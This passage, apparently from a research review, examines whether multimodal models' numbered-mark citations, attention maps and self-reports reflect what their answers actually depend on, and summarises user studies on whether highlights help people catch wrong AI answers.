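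They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models on four tasks. Besides the film task, two tasks gave the same mathematical problem as text and as an image. In the fourth, they divided six camera views from a car into two sets of three and withheld one set. Testing each model on each task with either half of the input missing gave 80 settings.

| Task | Answers predicted to change | Answers that changed |
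|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Function parity (odd, even or neither) | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These are medians across the settings for each task. In 78 of the 80 settings, more answers changed than the models had predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. On the mathematical tasks, it was reasonable to predict no change because both versions contained the same information, but the models overestimated their ability to read the two versions equally well.

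Models' warnings that their input was insufficient were usually correct. On the film task, supplying the missing input changed the answer in 77.6% of the cases with a warning, but only 13.9% of the answers that changed had come with one. On the driving questions, the figures were 100% and 58.6%. These warnings therefore deserve attention, but a model's statement that the evidence is sufficient gives little reason to believe that it is.

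The film figures overstate the effect of the missing input. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, and the open models' genre lists changed on more than half of the films just because the prompt also asked for a self-report. When Javadov and colleagues used the same plain prompt before and after supplying the input, the open models still changed 60.6% of their answers, compared with a predicted 8.8%. This comparison removes the effect of the prompt, but some of the remaining change may occur because the models are sensitive to any new input.

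The wording of the question mattered too. The standard prompt told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that instruction, two of the open models predicted changes for 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%. Across four alternative wordings, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons. The main experiments ran with extended reasoning switched off, but a repeat with it switched on, using two small Gemma models, gave similar results.

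The models also explained their answers to the complete input by stating what they would have answered from each half alone. In 14.3% of cases on the film task, these explanations implied that neither half was enough. When the researchers ran each half separately, they found that neither half reproduced the model's original answer in 38.0% of cases.

The driving questions can be compared with citations because annotators had labeled which camera view contained the evidence. When a model's account credited only one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. The models could therefore identify relevant evidence well while misjudging what their answers depended on. The test included only 55 driving questions, but the same distinction applies to a cited mark, which can point to relevant evidence even if the answer did not depend on it.

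### Applying the three designs to a cited mark

None of these experiments used numbered marks, but each could be adapted to use them. Suppose the boy's umbrella is labeled 1 and the woman's is labeled 2, and a model answers, "The boy's umbrella is blue, see mark 1."

An experimenter would redirect the evidence by asking about the woman instead. The model should now answer "red" and cite mark 2. Hiding the umbrella at mark 2 should affect the new answer, and hiding the one at mark 1 should no longer matter. If hiding the umbrella at mark 1 still changes the answer, the model may be mixing up the two umbrellas even though its citations look right. This is the only one of the three designs that tests whether the cited region contributes to the particular answer it is cited for. It works only when the same picture can support different answers to different questions.

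Attention maps require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. In a marked image, the model could also attend to the boy's umbrella because it is reading the number printed there. A map could still suggest which regions to hide. If the model cites mark 1 but attends mostly to mark 2, hiding each region in turn would show which one the answer depends on.

An experimenter can ask a model to predict its own behavior without any special access to it. Before hiding the umbrella at mark 1, the experimenter could ask whether the model's answer would change, and to what. The missing-input results suggest that a prediction of no change would often be wrong, but those results come from withholding whole images, texts or sets of camera views. A model might be better or worse at predicting the effect of losing one small region.

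The findings conflict most over attention. Lv and colleagues treat a bright area on an attention map as something the model saw, but the GQA result shows that hiding such areas may matter no more than hiding random ones. The V* result shows the opposite for a component trained to find evidence. An attention map therefore needs its own hiding test, on the same model and kind of question, before anyone uses it to judge a citation.

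Citations and self-reports can also overstate or understate how much an answer depends on particular evidence. In the blackout tests on real videos, models cited regions that their answers barely depended on. In the missing-input study, models reported that absent evidence would make no difference when it did. Both errors could arise if a model's account describes what looks relevant to the question instead of how the model reached its answer, but neither study tested this.

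## Studies of people checking answers against highlighted regions

A citation helps a reader check an answer only if it makes wrong answers easier to tell from right ones. To test this, a study has to measure both the share of wrong answers that people reject and the share of right answers that they accept. Someone who accepts every answer accepts 100% of the right ones but rejects 0% of the wrong ones. Ratings of how much people like or trust the citations don't measure either share.

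### ChartCitor's user study

*ChartCitor* (Goswami, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds citations to an existing answer about a chart, as ChartLens does. GPT-4V first converts the chart into a table. Software redraws the chart from the table, and GPT-4V corrects the table until the redrawn chart matches the original. Language models then split the answer into separate claims and describe every row, column and cell of the table. They discard rows and columns that seem unrelated and rank the remaining cells by how well they support the claims.

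ChartCitor uses Set-of-Marks prompting in its last step. A detector finds the bars, slices and line segments, GPT-4V picks the marks that correspond to the chosen cells, and the system draws boxes around them. ChartCitor scored 27.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct chart elements. The detector and marks without the earlier steps scored 18.6, and GPT-4V's own coordinates scored 12.5.

In the user study, five participants looked at 250 question-answer pairs with their charts and rated the accuracy and usefulness of the citations from ChartCitor and GPT-4o. They rated 41% of ChartCitor's citations completely accurate and 17% somewhat accurate, compared with 28% and 15% for GPT-4o. The paper gives the share of completely inaccurate citations as 17% for ChartCitor and 31% for GPT-4o, so its statement that ChartCitor had more of them is probably a slip. One participant said the citations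 could cut the work on ten documents from five hours to 20 minutes, but Goswami and colleagues don't report timing anyone.

The ChartCitor paper concludes that the system increases users' trust. But participants rated the citations and didn't have to decide which answers were wrong, and nobody worked without citations for comparison. About four in ten of ChartCitor's citations received neither of the two favourable ratings, so users who trusted the system more because it showed boxes would sometimes be trusting bad boxes.

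People may not notice how an explanation affects them, so their opinions of it are a poor substitute for testing its effect. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave physicians AI advice on chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation affected their diagnoses and their trust, even when they were unaware of it. Yet trust is a common measure in this field. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations were associated with higher perceived trust.

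### Error detection with and without highlights

The experiment closest to numbered marks used text. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which a language model repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then puts matching tags around those facts in its answer. Software displays the tags as coloured highlights. The researchers chose 60 right and 60 wrong responses to arithmetic and reading questions, and made a copy of each without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see responses either with or without highlights. Each student judged ten responses, with at most two minutes for each.

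Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two similar experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The models classified images rather than writing answers, but the participants faced a similar decision about whether to accept the output.

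| Participants and highlights | Wrong outputs rejected, without → with | Right outputs accepted, without → with | Time per item, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, coloured text | 72.2% → 54.8% | 78.8% → 84.5% | 62 s → 47 s |
| Factory workers, heatmaps | 86.4% → 96.9% | 93.5% → 98.6% | 5.0 s → 4.9 s |
| Radiologists, heatmaps | 57.7% → 50.8% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 10.7 s → 10.3 s |

With highlights, all three groups accepted more correct outputs, but only the factory workers also rejected more wrong ones. The students decided faster with highlights and accepted 45% of wrong answers, compared with 28% without them. If the student groups with and without highlights were about the same size, that 17-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' 6-point gain on correct answers has a margin of about 12 points, so it could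 be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise users' accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. By their figures, this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, users would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But a user who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well users check answers when most answers are right.

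The radiologists' results show the same pattern. Their accuracy, averaged over X-rays with and without lesions, rose from 79.1% to 83.8% because they followed more of the AI's correct advice, although they overruled less of its wrong advice. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each of the two experiments, so the figures for rejecting wrong outputs could easily differ with other images.

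*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

The factory workers probably benefited because the heatmap led them to something they could judge at a glance, such as a missing component. People recruited online improved almost as much on the same task, so it can't have required much expertise. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to interpret, even when a radiologist knows where to look. In the students' arithmetic questions, the highlighted facts could be right even when the calculation that followed was wrong.

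### Boxes that contain the whole answer

Checking should be easiest when the answer is printed inside the cited box. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, which answers questions about scanned pages. It predicts a heatmap of relevant areas, uses that to place a box, crops the page to the box, and reads the answer from the crop alone. The final reading step therefore can't use anything outside the box, though the choice of box still depends on the whole page.

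In one example, the system boxed the right number for a year's publication expenses but read 10,596 as 10,646. A person who looked in the box could correct the error. In another, the system gave the amount of a bill as $1,000.00 and cited an area with no readable text.

Seventeen people, mostly students, judged six answers shown with the box and heatmap. They recognised 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. They then worked on six new questions without seeing the system's answers. They answered correctly 88% of the time when the system had been right, and 15% of the time when it had been wrong.

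These results are encouraging, but only two of the six answers in the first part were wrong, so participants made only 34 judgements of wrong answers. The study also had no group without boxes, so the participants might have caught the same errors by reading the page.

The design also reduces accuracy. On the DocVQA benchmark, CoExVQA scored 0.43 for how closely its answers matched the reference text, compared with 0.77 for the model it was built on. The design suits only questions whose answer is written in one place.

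### Why people accept a wrong answer with a relevant region

People tend to take a relevant highlight as a sign that the answer is right. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues showed participants a photograph and a question and asked them to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some also saw a map of the model's attention. Participants predicted correctly 56.9% of the time with the map and 57.2% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. They expected the model to succeed more often when the map covered the part of the photograph a person would look at.

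The maps gave them little reason to do so, because the maps' agreement with where people look was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a photograph showed. It attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when the truck was a dump truck, so the highlight gave no hint of the error.

Ray and colleagues then added a second map of areas where the model was likely to make a mistake. With one version, people predicted 60.4% of the model's failures, up from 49.3% with no maps, but their accuracy on its successes fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. In another version, the attention map came from a component trained to imitate where people look. This map seemed more relevant, but people predicted only 55.1% of the failures. A highlight that looks more sensible can therefore be less useful as a warning. The program behind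 the error maps was right about 70% of the time when predicting whether the model would succeed, which was better than the people who saw its maps, so a plain warning might have helped them more.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, also reports that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. Someone who checks only whether an explanation is accurate can therefore accept a bad conclusion.

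People don't reliably become more cautious when a highlight is obviously irrelevant, either. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4% with ordinary AI predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3% with predictions from deliberately biased models. Explanations didn't reduce that harm, even though they explicitly pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

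### A relevant mark beside an uncited contradiction

Suppose a photograph shows a post with two parking signs, which software has numbered 3 and 5. Sign 3 reads "2-hour parking, 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Saturday". Sign 5, lower down, reads "No parking Tuesday, 7 to 11 am, street cleaning". A driver asks whether they can park there at 9 am on a Tuesday, and the model replies, "Yes, for up to two hours, see mark 3."

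The driver looks at sign 3, which is the sign the model meant and does allow two hours at that time. Only one of the four claims a reader can take from a cited mark is false here, namely that the region is enough to support the answer. The driver can't discover this from sign 3, because the evidence against the answer is on sign 5.

A blackout test might not expose the problem. If the model relied only on sign 3, hiding that sign could change the answer, and the citation would pass as faithful. The fault is that the model ignored sign 5, so hiding that sign would leave the answer at "yes". A model that had taken sign 5 into account would have said "no" until the sign was hidden.

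How software displays the citation affects whether the driver can notice sign 5. Cropping the photograph to sign 3 would remove sign 5, and darkening everything except sign 3 would obscure it, but outlining sign 3 would leave both signs visible. Indrehus and colleagues asked their participants to choose between an outline and a dark overlay. Eleven preferred the outline, partly because it hid less of the page, and five preferred the overlay.

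The prompt could also ask for contrary evidence:

> Answer the question and list the marks that support your answer. Then list any marks that could count against it, and explain why they don't change your answer.

A model that missed sign 5 the first time may miss it again, so software could highlight every sign on the post, including those the model didn't cite. ChartCitor has no comparable step. It searches for cells that support the answer it receives and discards rows and columns that seem unrelated, so users would have to look for contrary evidence themselves.

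### How often people question an answer

Highlights can help only people who check the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot responses and the users' next messages, taken from publicly shared and volunteered conversations. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as asking for evidence or confirmation, disputing the answer, or doing neither. Users asked or disputed in 28.7% of the exchanges.

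This figure doesn't measure the share of answers that people verified, because the data don't record clicks on sources or browsing outside the conversation. Someone who opened a link, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as accepting it. The study also left out responses that received no reply. But asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only sends the question back to the same model.

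Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five suitable exchanges, users expressed doubt or disagreement more than 70% of the time. Some people may therefore use citations heavily while many others hardly look at them.

Users often had little to inspect. About 32% of responses referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Users were more likely to question or dispute responses with a web address, though the address may not have been the reason. The conversations weren't chosen for having images, so they can't show how often people would look up a mark in the image.

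### Measurements missing for numbered marks

No published study appears to have measured whether numbered marks help people catch a multimodal model's mistakes. The experiments above used coloured text, heatmaps or boxes. With numbered marks, the reader also has to find the number in the picture and work out which object it belongs to. That could slow people down or lead them to the wrong region, but it could also make them look at more of the picture than a highlight would.

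A direct test would give three groups the same images, questions and answers. One group would see only the answer, another would see the answer with mark numbers and the numbered image, and the third would see the answer with the cited regions highlighted. The answers would need identical wording, because wording alone can change how much people rely on an AI. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when a language model presented a list of possible diagnoses, and did best with step-by-step reasoning.

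The wrong answers should include some that cite an irrelevant mark, some that cite a relevant mark the model misread, and some that omit a contradicting region, as in the parking example. Researchers would need to report how many of each kind people accepted, how long they took, and whether they looked at any uncited marks. Detecting a difference as large as the one among the students would take about 120 judgements of wrong answers per group, and more if each person judged several.

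People who can't see the image need a separate study. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) warns that users are especially likely to over-rely on explanations when they can't see the image, as when a blind person asks about a photograph. That person can't check a mark number against the photograph, but the number may still make the answer sound better supported.
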